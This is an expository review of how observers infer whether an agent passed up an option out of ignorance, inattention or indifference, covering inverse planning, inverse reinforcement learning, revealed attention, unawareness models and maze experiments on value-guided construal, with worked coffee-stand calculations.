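# Ignorance, inattention or indifference: inferring why an agent ignored a relevant option

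## Three reasons an agent passes up an option

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists all study how to infer what someone values from what that person does. The one who acts is called the agent, and the person or program that watches and draws the conclusion is called the observer. Choices are the usual evidence. If a shopper takes pears and leaves the apples, the observer guesses that she prefers pears. That guess assumes that she knew about the apples and weighed them against the pears, but shoppers often do neither.

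A commuter buys the same coffee at the same station kiosk every morning. One day, carrying the cup she just paid for, she walks past a new stand that is giving away better coffee. She may not know that the coffee is free. The sign may have been in front of her while she was thinking about her train. Or she may have seen the stand, considered it and not cared. An observer sees the same behavior in each case, but only in the last does it directly show what she thinks of the coffee.

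### Where the boundaries run

Ignorance means the agent has no information that the option exists or that she can use it. A commuter who sees the stand but takes it for an ordinary shop is ignorant because she has no information that the coffee is free. Inattention means the information is in view or in memory but missing from the representation she plans with. Indifference means the representation includes the option, but she gives it little or no value.

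So a sign she looked at and did not notice counts as inattention, and so does a leaflet she read on Monday and did not recall on Thursday. If the sign was around the corner, she was ignorant of it. The distinction is harder to draw when an object is in plain view. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2023), in *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)*, list what can go wrong: people see the object and forget it, doubt what they saw, see it without noticing, see only a smudge, process it unconsciously, or fail to register it at all, as can happen during rapid eye movements. The definition above puts all of these under inattention, though the last is a stretch. Some evidence suggests that these failures differ from ignorance. In experiments that Nartker and colleagues describe, people who reported nothing unusual had still taken in some information, because they did better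 than chance when asked whether the object had been on the left or the right, or whether it was blue or red.

Watching alone does little to separate inattention from indifference. Hyman, Sarb and Wise-Swanson (2014), in *Failure to see money on a tree*, clipped three dollar bills to a branch at head height over a campus path. Of 63 people who were talking or texting on a phone, 4 stopped to look at the money or took it, compared with 66 of 333 others. The researchers counted only stopping or taking as a sign of awareness, so a student who saw the bills and didn't care was counted the same as one who didn't see them. Comparing the groups helps a little. Using a phone presumably does not change what three dollars are worth, so the lower rate among phone users suggests inattention, although stopping is also less convenient in the middle of a call. The comparison does not explain why 80% of the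 other walkers also passed the money by.

The commuter might also walk past the stand for two reasons that are easily confused with indifference. She may dislike the coffee, which gives it a negative value, and would take some trouble to avoid it. Or she may want it, but not enough to queue for ten minutes. A commuter who wants the coffee would join a shorter queue, but an indifferent one would still walk past. An observer who records only that the coffee "was not worth it" will predict wrongly when the queue is short.

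An agent may also pass up an option because it planned badly. The commuter knew about the free coffee, considered it and wanted it, but planned to get it after buying a newspaper, and by then the train had arrived. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes an observer program that handles failures of this kind. In one puzzle, the agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key to get closer, but it needed to collect two more keys before setting out, so it never reaches the gem. The program models the agent as searching only so far ahead, acting on the partial plan and then searching again, so it can infer from the failed attempt that the agent wanted the blue gem.

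Temptation is another form of bad planning. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe an agent who sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. The agent did not foresee how much more tempting the doughnuts would be up close. An observer who accepts this explanation must infer that the agent values the café more than the doughnuts it ate, because otherwise it would not have headed for the café.

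Planning error and inattention can be hard to tell apart from an agent's moves. The gem-seeker includes all the keys in its model of the puzzle but stops planning before it works out that it needs them. An agent that left those keys out of its model could make the same moves.

### When the thing ignored is an obstacle

The same three explanations apply when an agent fails to avoid something it should have avoided. Suppose a driver crosses a patch of ice and slides into a parked car. She may not have known about the ice. It may have been in plain view, but she didn't consider it when planning. Or she may have considered it and not cared about skidding. A reward-only model assumes that the agent knew and considered everything, and infers only rewards, which are numbers representing how much the agent values each outcome. It can therefore explain the crash only by inferring that she did not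 mind the collision.

When the route over the ice is shorter, a reward-only observer can explain the agent's choice by inferring that she doesn't mind the ice. When a collision gains the agent nothing, the observer has to infer that she wants it. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) give two examples in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. Someone who waits to cross the road while standing in a bike lane would seem to be trying to get hit by a bicycle, and a driver who merges toward a car in her blind spot would seem to want to ram it.

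An observer who infers only rewards can try to explain inattention as an unusual preference, but that explanation may fit the behavior poorly. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver on a grid who earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 100 for hitting a parked car and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Ice itself carries no penalty, but it makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4. The simulated driver tended to leave ice out of its plan, so it drove over patches that a fully attentive driver would avoid. The researchers then fitted a model that assumed full attention and could add a bonus for driving on ice. The model fit poorly. The fitted driver behaved more erratically, sometimes missed the goal, and largely avoided one of two patches that the original driver had visited about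 equally. The researchers chose the scenario to show that this failure can occur, so the result doesn't indicate how often it does.

Sometimes the observer can rule out indifference before looking at the behaviour. Police officers, for example, care whether there is a gun in a car they stop. In *Inattentional blindness for a gun during a simulated police vehicle stop*, Simons and Schlosser put a gun in view on a car's dashboard. According to the review *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, about 58% of the police trainees and a third of the experienced officers failed to notice it.

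An agent can also steer around an obstacle without being aware of it. Hyman and colleagues placed a signboard on a path and questioned walkers just after they had gone around it. Among those who agreed to answer, 83% of walkers not on the phone knew they had passed a signboard, compared with 63% of those on a call. Some of the others may have noticed the sign and forgotten it within a few steps, but in either case the representation that guided their walking included it. A person's later report is therefore an imperfect test of what was in the plan.

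### Running a planner backwards

Inverse planning is the main formal method for weighing these explanations against each other. It starts from an ordinary planner, a procedure that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns what the agent should do. The usual framework is a Markov decision process, which lists the situations the agent can be in, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each next situation, and the rewards. The planner then computes a value Q for every action, which is the immediate reward plus the rewards the agent can expect afterwards.

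People do not always take the best action, so most models add a softmax choice rule:

P(action) = exp(β × Q(action)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

The agent is more likely to choose better actions, but it can still choose worse ones. The parameter β sets how reliably it chooses the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action.

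The observer uses Bayes' rule to reason backward from the agent's actions to the hypotheses that could explain them. For each hypothesis, the observer multiplies how plausible it was beforehand (its prior) by how probable the observed actions would be if it were true. Hypotheses that made the actions likely become more probable relative to the others.

The standard starting point is *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). Baker and colleagues showed people animations of an "alien" moving through a simple maze, asked which of three marked goals it was heading for, and compared the answers with the output of inverse planning models. In some mazes the alien passed up a gap in the wall and went around the wall instead. Participants then thought it less likely that the alien was heading for the goal that the gap would have brought closer. This inference is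 sound if the alien knew about the gap. Baker and colleagues assumed in their models that the agent saw the whole environment and so had complete and accurate beliefs about it. They described this as a special case of a broader scheme that includes the agent's beliefs, and left that scheme to later work.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine-learning form of the same problem. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes IRL, which recovers a reward function under which the behaviour is approximately optimal, from Bayesian inverse planning, which treats the behaviour as the output of a possibly limited planner and infers the intent behind it. The two overlap considerably, and many authors use Bayes' rule for both.

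To represent all three readings the observer needs three unknowns: the reward R, the belief b, and the construal c, which is the simplified version of the task, with some objects or details left out, that the agent plans with. Writing a for the actions:

P(R, b, c | a) ∝ P(a | R, b, c) × P(R, b, c)

The probability of a reward R, a belief b and a construal c given the actions a is proportional to the probability that a planner with that reward, belief and construal would take those actions, times the prior probability of the combination. If the agent is ignorant, b is a belief that the free coffee does not exist or costs money. If the agent is inattentive, c leaves out the stand. If the agent is indifferent, R assigns the coffee a low value. The model represents planning errors in P(a | R, b, c), which describes how the planner chooses actions, rather than in R, b or c.

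A reward-only model deletes b and c. It fixes the belief at the way the world really is and the construal at the full task, which leaves

P(R | a) ∝ P(a | R) × P(R)

An invented example shows how much the deletion can matter. Suppose the kiosk coffee is worth 2 to the commuter, the free coffee is worth 4 if she would like it and 0 if she is indifferent, and β = 1. A reward-only observer starts 80% sure that she would like the free coffee. Under the softmax rule, she goes to the kiosk on 12% of mornings if she would like the free coffee and on 88% if she is indifferent. One kiosk visit lowers the observer's probability that she would like the free coffee from 80% to 35%. Five visits in a row lower it to about 1 in 5,500.

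Now suppose the observer allows an even chance that the free coffee is missing from her plan all week, whether or not she would like it. The same five mornings leave the estimate at 72%, and the observer is about 90% sure that the coffee was never in the plan. On these numbers, even an indifferent commuter would try the free cup about one morning in eight, so the coffee's absence from her plan best explains five kiosk visits in a row. But the observer still cannot tell whether she was ignorant or inattentive, because both make the five visits equally likely and so leave the relative odds of the two unchanged.

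Published joint models infer rewards or goals together with what the agent knew or represented, but they often include only one of b and c. The formula in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) covers goals and beliefs, and its softmax rule uses the cost of reaching the goal from the state the agent believes it is in. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) also enumerates every pairing of a candidate goal with a candidate belief. Rane and colleagues infer rewards together with a construal.

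In their main example, Alice wants coffee from a bakery that she can reach only by cutting through an unlocked building, and she settles for a fast-food place. The story describes her as "unaware" that such buildings are there, while the instructions for the matching experiment say that a goal may seem out of reach if the person "is not paying attention". The model uses one variable for both ignorance and inattention. This is enough if the observer only wants to know which shop Alice prefers, but the model cannot distinguish whether she needed to be told about the building or reminded of it.

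### What each reading implies about values

Ignorance leaves the observer's prior opinion of the agent's tastes as it was. Indifference lowers the estimate. What inattention does to it is disputed.

Evans and colleagues give a clear case of ignorance. An agent takes a path that leads past a noodle shop, which is closed. If the agent thought the shop was open, the path suggests that it likes noodles. If it didn't think so, the path is equally plausible whether or not it likes noodles, so the observer learns nothing about that preference. This argument assumes that whether the agent knew about an option doesn't depend on how much it would have cared. That assumption can fail, since people who love coffee may ask around about new stands. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) deals with agents who pay for information, and estimates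 both their utilities and what the information costs them. If such an agent hasn't found out about an option, that is mild evidence that it doesn't care much about it.

With inattention, the disagreement is about that dependence. Once the stand is missing from the construal, the commuter's actions carry no further information about its value, so any further inference has to come from why it was missing. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, hold that people choose construals by weighing usefulness for the plan against complexity. If so, a stand that would have improved her morning was more likely to be included, and its absence is some evidence against her liking the coffee. But people can care about things that aren't useful for the plan. A driver may leave a car on the far shoulder out of her construal because it makes no difference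 to her route, even though she would hate to hit it.

Banerjee and colleagues keep the weighing of usefulness and add habit as a second influence on attention. In their example, someone who learned to drive in North Dakota will watch for ice by default, while someone from southern California may ignore it, although neither wants to skid. When inattention comes from habit, the estimate of how much the agent values the option should be about the same as if she hadn't known about it. A commuter who stopped reading station signs years ago would miss the coffee stand whether or not she would have liked the coffee.

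## What behaviour can reveal in principle

In the coffee example so far, the observer treated ignorance and inattention as one possibility. To separate them, the observer needs the probability that the commuter knows about the free coffee, say 0.8, and the probability that she considers it if she knows, say 0.75. Suppose the kiosk coffee is worth 1 to her, and the free coffee is worth 3 if she would like it and 0 if she is indifferent. The observer thinks 3 and 0 are equally likely, and the softmax parameter β is 2. These numbers are made up to illustrate what each kind of evidence does.

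### One missed coffee

If the free coffee is in her plan, the softmax rule gives the probability that she walks past it anyway:

If she would like it: exp(2 × 1) ÷ (exp(2 × 1) + exp(2 × 3)) = 7.4 ÷ 410.8 = 0.018

If she is indifferent: exp(2 × 1) ÷ (exp(2 × 1) + exp(2 × 0)) = 7.4 ÷ 8.4 = 0.881

A reward-only observer assumes that the coffee was in her plan. The even prior odds cancel, so after seeing her walk past once, the observer puts the probability that she would like it at 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.881), or 2%.

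A joint observer allows for three cases. She is ignorant with probability 0.2, inattentive with probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, and considers the coffee with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If she is ignorant or inattentive she is certain to walk past, whatever her tastes. So the probability of a missed coffee is:

If she would like it: 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.018 = 0.41

If she is indifferent: 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.881 = 0.93

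The joint observer's estimate is 0.41 ÷ (0.41 + 0.93), or about 31%. Swapping the 0.8 and the 0.75 would not change it, because only their product matters.

Now suppose that the next morning the observer reminds her of what she already knows, without telling her anything new. If she was inattentive, she now considers the coffee. If she was ignorant, the reminder has nothing to work on and she walks past again. Suppose she takes the coffee. She must have known about it, so the observer drops the ignorant case and multiplies what is left by the probability of taking a coffee that is in the plan, which is 0.982 if she would like it and 0.119 if she is indifferent:

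If she would like it: (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.018) × 0.982 = 0.207

If she is indifferent: (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.881) × 0.119 = 0.087

The estimate rises to 0.207 ÷ (0.207 + 0.087), or about 70%.

If the observer instead tells her everything and she still walks past, the coffee is in her plan for certain. The two products are then 0.41 × 0.018 = 0.0074 and 0.93 × 0.881 = 0.82, so the estimate falls to about 1%.

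The same arithmetic gives the other outcomes. The last three columns give the probability of each explanation for the first missed coffee.

| What happens after the first missed coffee | She would like it | She was ignorant | She was inattentive | She had considered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 31% | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Reminded, she takes it | 70% | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| Reminded, she walks past | 19% | 38% | 17% | 45% |
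| Fully informed, she takes it | 78% | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| Fully informed, she walks past | 1% | 22% | 22% | 56% |
| Reminded, she walks past; then informed, she takes it | 67% | 73% | 8% | 19% |

### Five tests

Telling the commuter about the coffee distinguishes indifference from the other two explanations. If she then takes it, she probably wasn't indifferent the day before. But telling her both gives her the information and brings it to mind, so it removes ignorance and inattention together and can't show which one was present. In the table, the two remain equal, at 43% each.

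A reminder only helps an agent who already has the information, so it can distinguish inattention from ignorance. If the reminder doesn't change her choice, she may be ignorant or indifferent, and the observer has to inform her to find out which. Using both tests distinguishes all three explanations, provided the reminder comes first, because informing her removes any ignorance the observer was trying to detect.

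It is hard to remind people of an option without also informing those who didn't know about it. "Have you thought about the free coffee?" tells them that there is free coffee. "Think back to Monday's leaflet" is better, although someone who never saw the leaflet may go and look for it.

The observer can also change what the option is worth. Suppose the stand starts adding a pastry that everyone values at 3. A commuter who had considered the coffee and didn't care for it now stops for the pastry 98% of the time. A commuter whose plan doesn't include the stand still walks past. So if a commuter walks past the better offer too, the observer can be about 99% sure that the stand was never in her plan, and the estimated probability that she would like the coffee goes back up from 31% to 49%. This test distinguishes indifference from ignorance and inattention, but not the latter two from each other.

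The calculation assumes that the pastry doesn't make anyone start considering the stand. That assumption is doubtful if people choose construals for their usefulness, as Ho, Abel and colleagues hold. A commuter who had left the stand out of her construal because it wasn't worth thinking about may include it when she hears about the pastry.

Sometimes the observer can wait until the commuter discovers the option. If a colleague hands her a free cup of coffee and she goes to the stand every day from then on, this is evidence that she wasn't indifferent before. The inference assumes that she would already have liked the coffee just as much the week before. Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, make a similar assumption explicit in their theory of how beliefs change as awareness grows. Their axiom is that a person's ranking of lotteries (gambles with known odds) does not depend on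 which courses of action she is considering.

A commuter's discovery of the stand separates ignorance from inattention only if the observer can see whether she learned something new or noticed something she already knew. Her later behaviour may help a little. People stop attending to things more easily than they forget them, so if she drifts back to the kiosk but returns to the stand whenever someone mentions it, she looks inattentive.

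The remaining test is to remove the option. Economists have shown that this can be informative even though she wasn't choosing the free coffee.

### Removing an option she didn't choose

In standard choice theory the agent compares everything available and picks her favourite, so taking away something she didn't pick makes no difference. In practice it sometimes does. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, work out what an observer can conclude when that happens. They assume that the agent picks her favourite from her consideration set, the options she actually compared. They write Γ(S) for the consideration set when the options in S are available, and add one condition:

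Γ(S) = Γ(S without y) whenever y is not in Γ(S)

If an agent isn't considering an option, removing it doesn't change her consideration set. A rule that meets this condition is called an attention filter.

The main result is that if an agent picks x from S, but picks something else when y is removed, she was considering y and prefers x to it. If she had not been considering y, removing it would have left her consideration set unchanged, and she would have picked x again as her favourite in that set. So she must have been considering y when she picked x, which means she prefers x to y.

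Suppose the commuter compares only the first two open coffee sellers she comes to. The free stand is first, the kiosk second and a bakery third. With all three open, she buys at the kiosk. One day the stand is missing, and she buys at the bakery. The observer can conclude that she had been considering the free coffee and liked the kiosk's better, which rules out both ignorance and inattention.

The method can also show that someone didn't consider an option. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a supermarket with four products, t, x, y and z, and a customer who visits only the first of two aisles. With everything in stock, that aisle has room only for y and z, and she takes z. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle and she takes x. When z sells out as well, t moves in and she takes t. Removing y changed her choice from z to x, so she prefers z to y. Removing z changed her choice from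 x to t, so she prefers x to z. So she hadn't considered x when everything was in stock and she took z.

This customer never chooses x when y is available, and she chooses y when only x and y are available. The economists Bernheim and Rangel proposed a criterion for judging welfare directly from choices, which implies that she is better off with y than with x. The removal argument implies that she prefers x to y, which is her true preference in this example. It reaches the correct conclusion because it includes an assumption about how she chooses.

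If removing options never changes her choice, the method reveals little about which options she considered. A commuter who always buys at the kiosk, whatever else is open, may have compared everything and liked the kiosk best, or she may never have looked elsewhere. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that the data cannot distinguish these cases. Firms face the same problem with a product that sells badly, since customers may dislike it or overlook it, and the remedies differ.

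Even a changed choice may leave much of the ranking unknown. Suppose someone picks x from {x, y, z}, x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. She may like z best but overlook it whenever y is available, or like x best but overlook it when z is the only alternative. She prefers x to y on both accounts, but they rank x and z differently. If z is the free coffee, the observer still doesn't know whether she likes it best or least.

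The condition on attention can fail too. If a crowded shelf hides products, removing one she never looked at may bring another into view. If she then chooses it, the observer would wrongly conclude she had considered the one removed. The proof also assumes she always picks her favourite. A softmax agent sometimes switches by chance, so the observer would need to see the change over many mornings.

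A more basic limit is that the method can't separate ignorance from inattention, because attention filters describe both. Masatlioglu and colleagues justify the condition with two kinds of agent. A computer buyer who has never heard of a model, and doesn't realise she is missing anything, won't notice when it goes off sale. A buyer who knows the full range but has time to inspect only a few models also has no reason to change her shortlist when a model that wasn't on it disappears. The observer may establish that neither buyer considered the model, but not that only one had heard of it.

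### Unawareness as a pattern of bets

*Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) defines unawareness through choices between what amount to bets. A bet assigns a sum of money to every possible state of the world. An event is null for an agent if she never cares how much a bet would pay in that event.

If the commuter knows that the stand's coffee is free, she cares what a bet pays if it is free but not what it pays if it isn't. If she is unsure, she cares about both payoffs. If the question has never occurred to her, she cares about neither. Schipper defines unawareness as this last pattern, in which the event that the coffee is free and its negation are both null.

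In an ordinary model of uncertainty, that pattern would mean she didn't care about money at all, because the two events, the coffee being free and the coffee not being free, together cover every state. Schipper therefore adds less detailed descriptions of the world, including some that omit a given event. The unaware commuter thinks in terms of a world without the stand, and only the payments attached to that world affect her choices.

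Bets are a good way to separate unawareness from indifference because the stakes are money. A commuter who can't stand coffee still cares about $50 that depends on whether it is free. Bets are less useful for separating ignorance from inattention. Someone who read the leaflet on Monday and has forgotten it by Thursday may treat the bets just as she would if she had never seen it. Schipper describes unawareness as a lack of conception, not of information, so someone who has noticed the stand and wonders whether its coffee is free counts as aware, even though she doesn't know that it is.

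These bets are also hard to use in practice, because a commuter who is offered a bet on whether the coffee is free learns from the offer that it might be. Schipper raises this difficulty with the example of a buyer who learns of new possibilities from the fine print of a contract. A full series of tests would also require the commuter to become unaware again between bets. Schipper suggests that it is more natural to read the theory as describing an observer's beliefs about what the decision maker would choose. Those beliefs would still need evidence from elsewhere.

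Even an agent's complete set of choices may have more than one explanation. An earlier paper, Schipper's *Revealed Unawareness* (2010), found the same link between unawareness and null events. It also described a rival model that assigns probability zero to some sets of states and predicts exactly the same choices as the unawareness model.

### Why more behaviour is not enough

All of these methods assume something about how the agent's desires lead to her actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without such assumptions. They suppose the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. Those situations can include ones where someone has reminded or informed her, so the observer also knows the results of the five tests.

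Armstrong and Mindermann divide the agent into a reward and a planner. The planner is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill, biases and lapses. The observer has to infer both the reward and the planner from the policy. This is impossible without further assumptions, because any reward fits the observed policy if it is paired with a planner that returns that policy whatever the reward is. The reward is therefore not identifiable, meaning that no amount of data about the policy would determine it.

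A program that guesses an agent's reward wrongly can serve her badly. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the program does on her behalf, some reward that fits her behaviour makes the loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

A planner that ignores its reward looks contrived, but preferring simpler explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that three absurd explanations count as very simple. In the coffee case, the first would be a commuter who wants nothing and happens to behave as she does. The second gets a reward of 1 for each thing she actually does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third gets −1 for each thing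 she does and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These explanations are short because each consists of the policy plus a few lines of code. Any explanation that reproduces the policy must contain at least roughly as much information as the policy does, so none can be much shorter. Also, for any sensible explanation, there is another of almost the same length in which every reward has the opposite sign and the planner pursues low rewards instead of high ones. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a commuter who likes good coffee and pursues it from one who hates good coffee and is reliably wrong about how to avoid it.

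Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record the size of each bias. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people are willing to pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their results hold only for programming languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but a language in which they were not would be unusual. The problem of the reversed rewards is serious even if the conjecture is false.

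Armstrong and Mindermann note that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone, which they call normative assumptions. They hope that the rest can be inferred from a few of these and enough data. They mention one early attempt, in which a flexible model of the planner starts close to softmax and then adapts to an agent with systematic faults.

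Evidence other than choices can support assumptions about planning. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) reviews economic research on attention, starting from the premise that standard choice data do not separate what people value from what they perceive. Masatlioglu and colleagues describe a way to collect more evidence, from work by Caplin and his co-authors, which is to record what a person would choose if she had to stop searching at any given moment. An observer can also find out where someone looked, or ask afterwards what she remembers.

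Another approach is to fix the reward. An experimenter can pay people for points in a maze, treat their remaining errors as facts about how they plan, and apply the results to people whose rewards are unknown. This still assumes that the participants want the money, because someone who hated money and planned against their own goals would behave in the same way. No experiment can remove the need for assumptions. But assuming that people who agree to work for money want it is far weaker than assuming that people know and consider everything. And an observer who accepts that the commuter plans sensibly when she catches her train has little reason to think that she plans against her own goals when she buys coffee.

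### When the observer's model of the agent is wrong

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can give wrong answers when the observer's assumptions are wrong. Steinhardt and Evans collect examples in an essay on the AI Alignment Forum. In one, someone walks to a café that has already closed, and an observer who assumes she has full knowledge infers that she wanted a walk. In another, someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want it for its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. The observer can also be wrong about which options exist. If the observer thinks an agent can do something that it can't, the agent will seem to value not doing it.

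In one of their cases, a person keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them. A model that assumes people never forget what they have learned might imply that she intends to keep resetting them. She once knew the passwords, so this mistaken inference comes from leaving inattention out of the model, and adding beliefs to the model would not obviously correct it.

Steinhardt and Evans also ran a small simulation. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. One observer program models her as planning perfectly apart from softmax noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task. When she then finishes it, the estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the program treats the whole episode as noise. A second program allows for her giving too much weight to immediate unpleasantness, and it never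 assigns a high probability to her not caring.

An observer can make such errors even with a model that predicts well. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a small error elsewhere in it might bring it below 99%, and the observer would then choose the model in which she enjoys boring tasks. The commuter is a harder case because, if she never considers the stand, the hypothesis that she is indifferent predicts her mornings nearly as well as the true explanation.

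Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how inaccurate a model of the agent can be before it leads to wrong inferences about rewards. They assume an observer with unlimited data, who finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if the model were right. The inference succeeds if that reward makes the same policies optimal as the true one does. If the model assumes perfect choice, success is guaranteed only when the model is exactly right. The softmax model leaves some room for error. With it, success is guaranteed if, and only if, the real agent gives every action some chance and gives the best actions the highest chance.

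This condition shows when inattention misleads an observer. Suppose the commuter would like the free coffee, which is worth 3 to her, and has an independent 60% chance of considering it each morning. She then takes it on 59% of mornings, and a softmax observer who knows nothing about attention will correctly conclude that she prefers it to the kiosk's coffee. If she considers it on fewer than about 51% of mornings, she mostly buys at the kiosk, and the observer will wrongly conclude that she prefers the coffee there. Observing more mornings only makes the observer more confident in this mistake. The same error occurs when her inattention comes from habit and the stand is never in her plan.

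Even with the right ranking, the observer can be wrong about how much she wants the free coffee. If β is 2, the observer must infer that the free coffee is worth about 1.18 to her to explain why she takes it on 59% of mornings. Suppose a queue forms that lowers its value to her by 1. The observer predicts that she won't join the queue, since 0.18 is less than the 1 she gets at the kiosk. In fact the free coffee is still worth 2 to her, and she will probably wait if she considers it. Skalse and Abate prove that if the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly, and not just pick out the best ones, the softmax model can be wrong only in its value of β.

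Ignorance can lead an observer into a different error. If Alice doesn't know that a building is unlocked, she plans her route to the bakery with a wrong idea of where her actions lead. An observer who assumes she knows is using the wrong transition probabilities for her. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to this error, or to a wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a later reward counts.

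Skalse and Abate's proofs require the inferred reward to make exactly the same policies optimal. They expected that an observer with a nearly correct model would infer a nearly correct reward, but left the question open. A later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measures the size of the errors and suggests that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This is a worst-case result and doesn't show how large the errors usually are. Skalse and Abate also point out that some of their negative results might not hold if the observer can rule out most reward functions beforehand.

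## Experiments on what people leave out of their plans

In the coffee example, the commuter had a 75% chance of considering an option she knew about, whether or not she would have liked it. Real lapses may be less random. Psychologists have studied them using on-screen mazes in which everyone has the same goal and can see every obstacle. A participant who overlooks an obstacle therefore can't be ignorant of it, and she has little reason to be indifferent to it, because walking into it wastes time. The remaining explanation is inattention, and the experiments test whether it follows rules.

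### A theory of what to leave out

Most of this work tests value-guided construal, the trade-off between usefulness and complexity that Ho, Abel and colleagues propose in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. They break a task down into causes and effects, such as walking into a couch and having to stop. A construal includes some of these effects and leaves out the rest. The theory scores each possible construal in four steps:

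1. Choose a subset of the objects.
2. Work out the best plan for a world in which only those objects exist.
3. Score that plan in the real task, where all the objects exist.
4. Subtract a cost of 1 for each object in the subset.

As a formula:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

Here c is the construal, π_c is the plan that would be best if c were the whole world, U(π_c) is the utility of that plan in the real task, and |c| is the number of objects in c. VOR stands for "value of representation", and the best construal is the one with the highest VOR.

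An invented maze on a seven-by-seven grid illustrates this. The agent starts at the left end of the middle row and wants to reach the right end, six steps away. Obstacle A fills the centre square, on the straight path between them, and obstacle B fills the bottom right corner. Each step lowers a plan's score by 1. A plan that runs into an obstacle scores −100, because the agent keeps pushing and never arrives.

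| Obstacles in the construal | What happens in the real maze | Score of the plan | Cost of the construal | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Walks into A | −100 | 0 | −100 |
| A | Goes around A in 8 steps | −8 | 1 | −9 |
| B | Walks into A | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A and B | Goes around A in 8 steps | −8 | 2 | −10 |

The agent does best by planning with A alone. No sensible route goes near the bottom right corner, so leaving out B makes the plan no worse and saves 1.

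B can be relevant even when it is far from the agent's route. Suppose instead that A is a wall five squares tall, with gaps above and below it, and that B blocks the lower gap. An agent that leaves out B thinks that both gaps are open and that each route takes 12 steps. Half the time it heads for the lower gap and gets stuck, so its plan scores −56 on average, and the VOR is −57. An agent that includes both obstacles always uses the upper gap, which gives a VOR of −14. B therefore belongs in the construal, even though an agent that includes it never enters the lower half of the maze.

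People don't always find the best construal, so Ho, Abel and colleagues applied the softmax rule to the choice of construal. They added up the probabilities of all the construals that contain an obstacle to get the probability that the obstacle is in the plan. They then compared this probability with what people noticed.

### What people noticed

In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven blue obstacles in each. Participants earned a small bonus if they kept moving. After each maze, the researchers highlighted the obstacles one at a time and asked, "How aware of the highlighted obstacle were you at any point?" Participants answered on an eight-point scale.

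Participants' average ratings roughly matched the theory's division of the 84 obstacles into those that were probably in people's plans and those that probably weren't. The effect size was 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match, so the theory's predictions were clearly informative but far from perfect.

Participants in this experiment could have noticed obstacles while moving, after they had finished planning. In a second experiment, with 162 people, the obstacles disappeared when participants took their first step but still blocked the way, so participants had to plan in advance. On half of the trials, the researchers stopped participants after two steps and asked how aware they were of the obstacles. The theory predicted the ratings whether or not participants were stopped early.

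Another 156 people worked through four "critical" mazes. These contained obstacles that were relevant to the plan but far from the best route, like B in the second invented maze. Half rated their awareness. The others took a memory test in which they saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. The theory predicted which obstacles they remembered correctly and how confident they were.

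Two more groups, of 167 and 179 people, never saw a whole maze. They uncovered obstacles one at a time by moving the mouse over them, and the theory predicted which ones they uncovered and for how long. A participant who leaves an obstacle covered has no information about where it is, so she is ignorant of it rather than inattentive to it. But the results suggest that people look for information that would help the plan they are making.

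Ho, Abel and colleagues also checked whether people simply remember what they have looked at or walked past. They showed new participants the same mazes as meaningless patterns and had them watch for a red dot, for as long as the original participants had spent planning. Other participants followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an original participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. The theory still helped predict the planners' answers after the researchers accounted for the control groups' answers.

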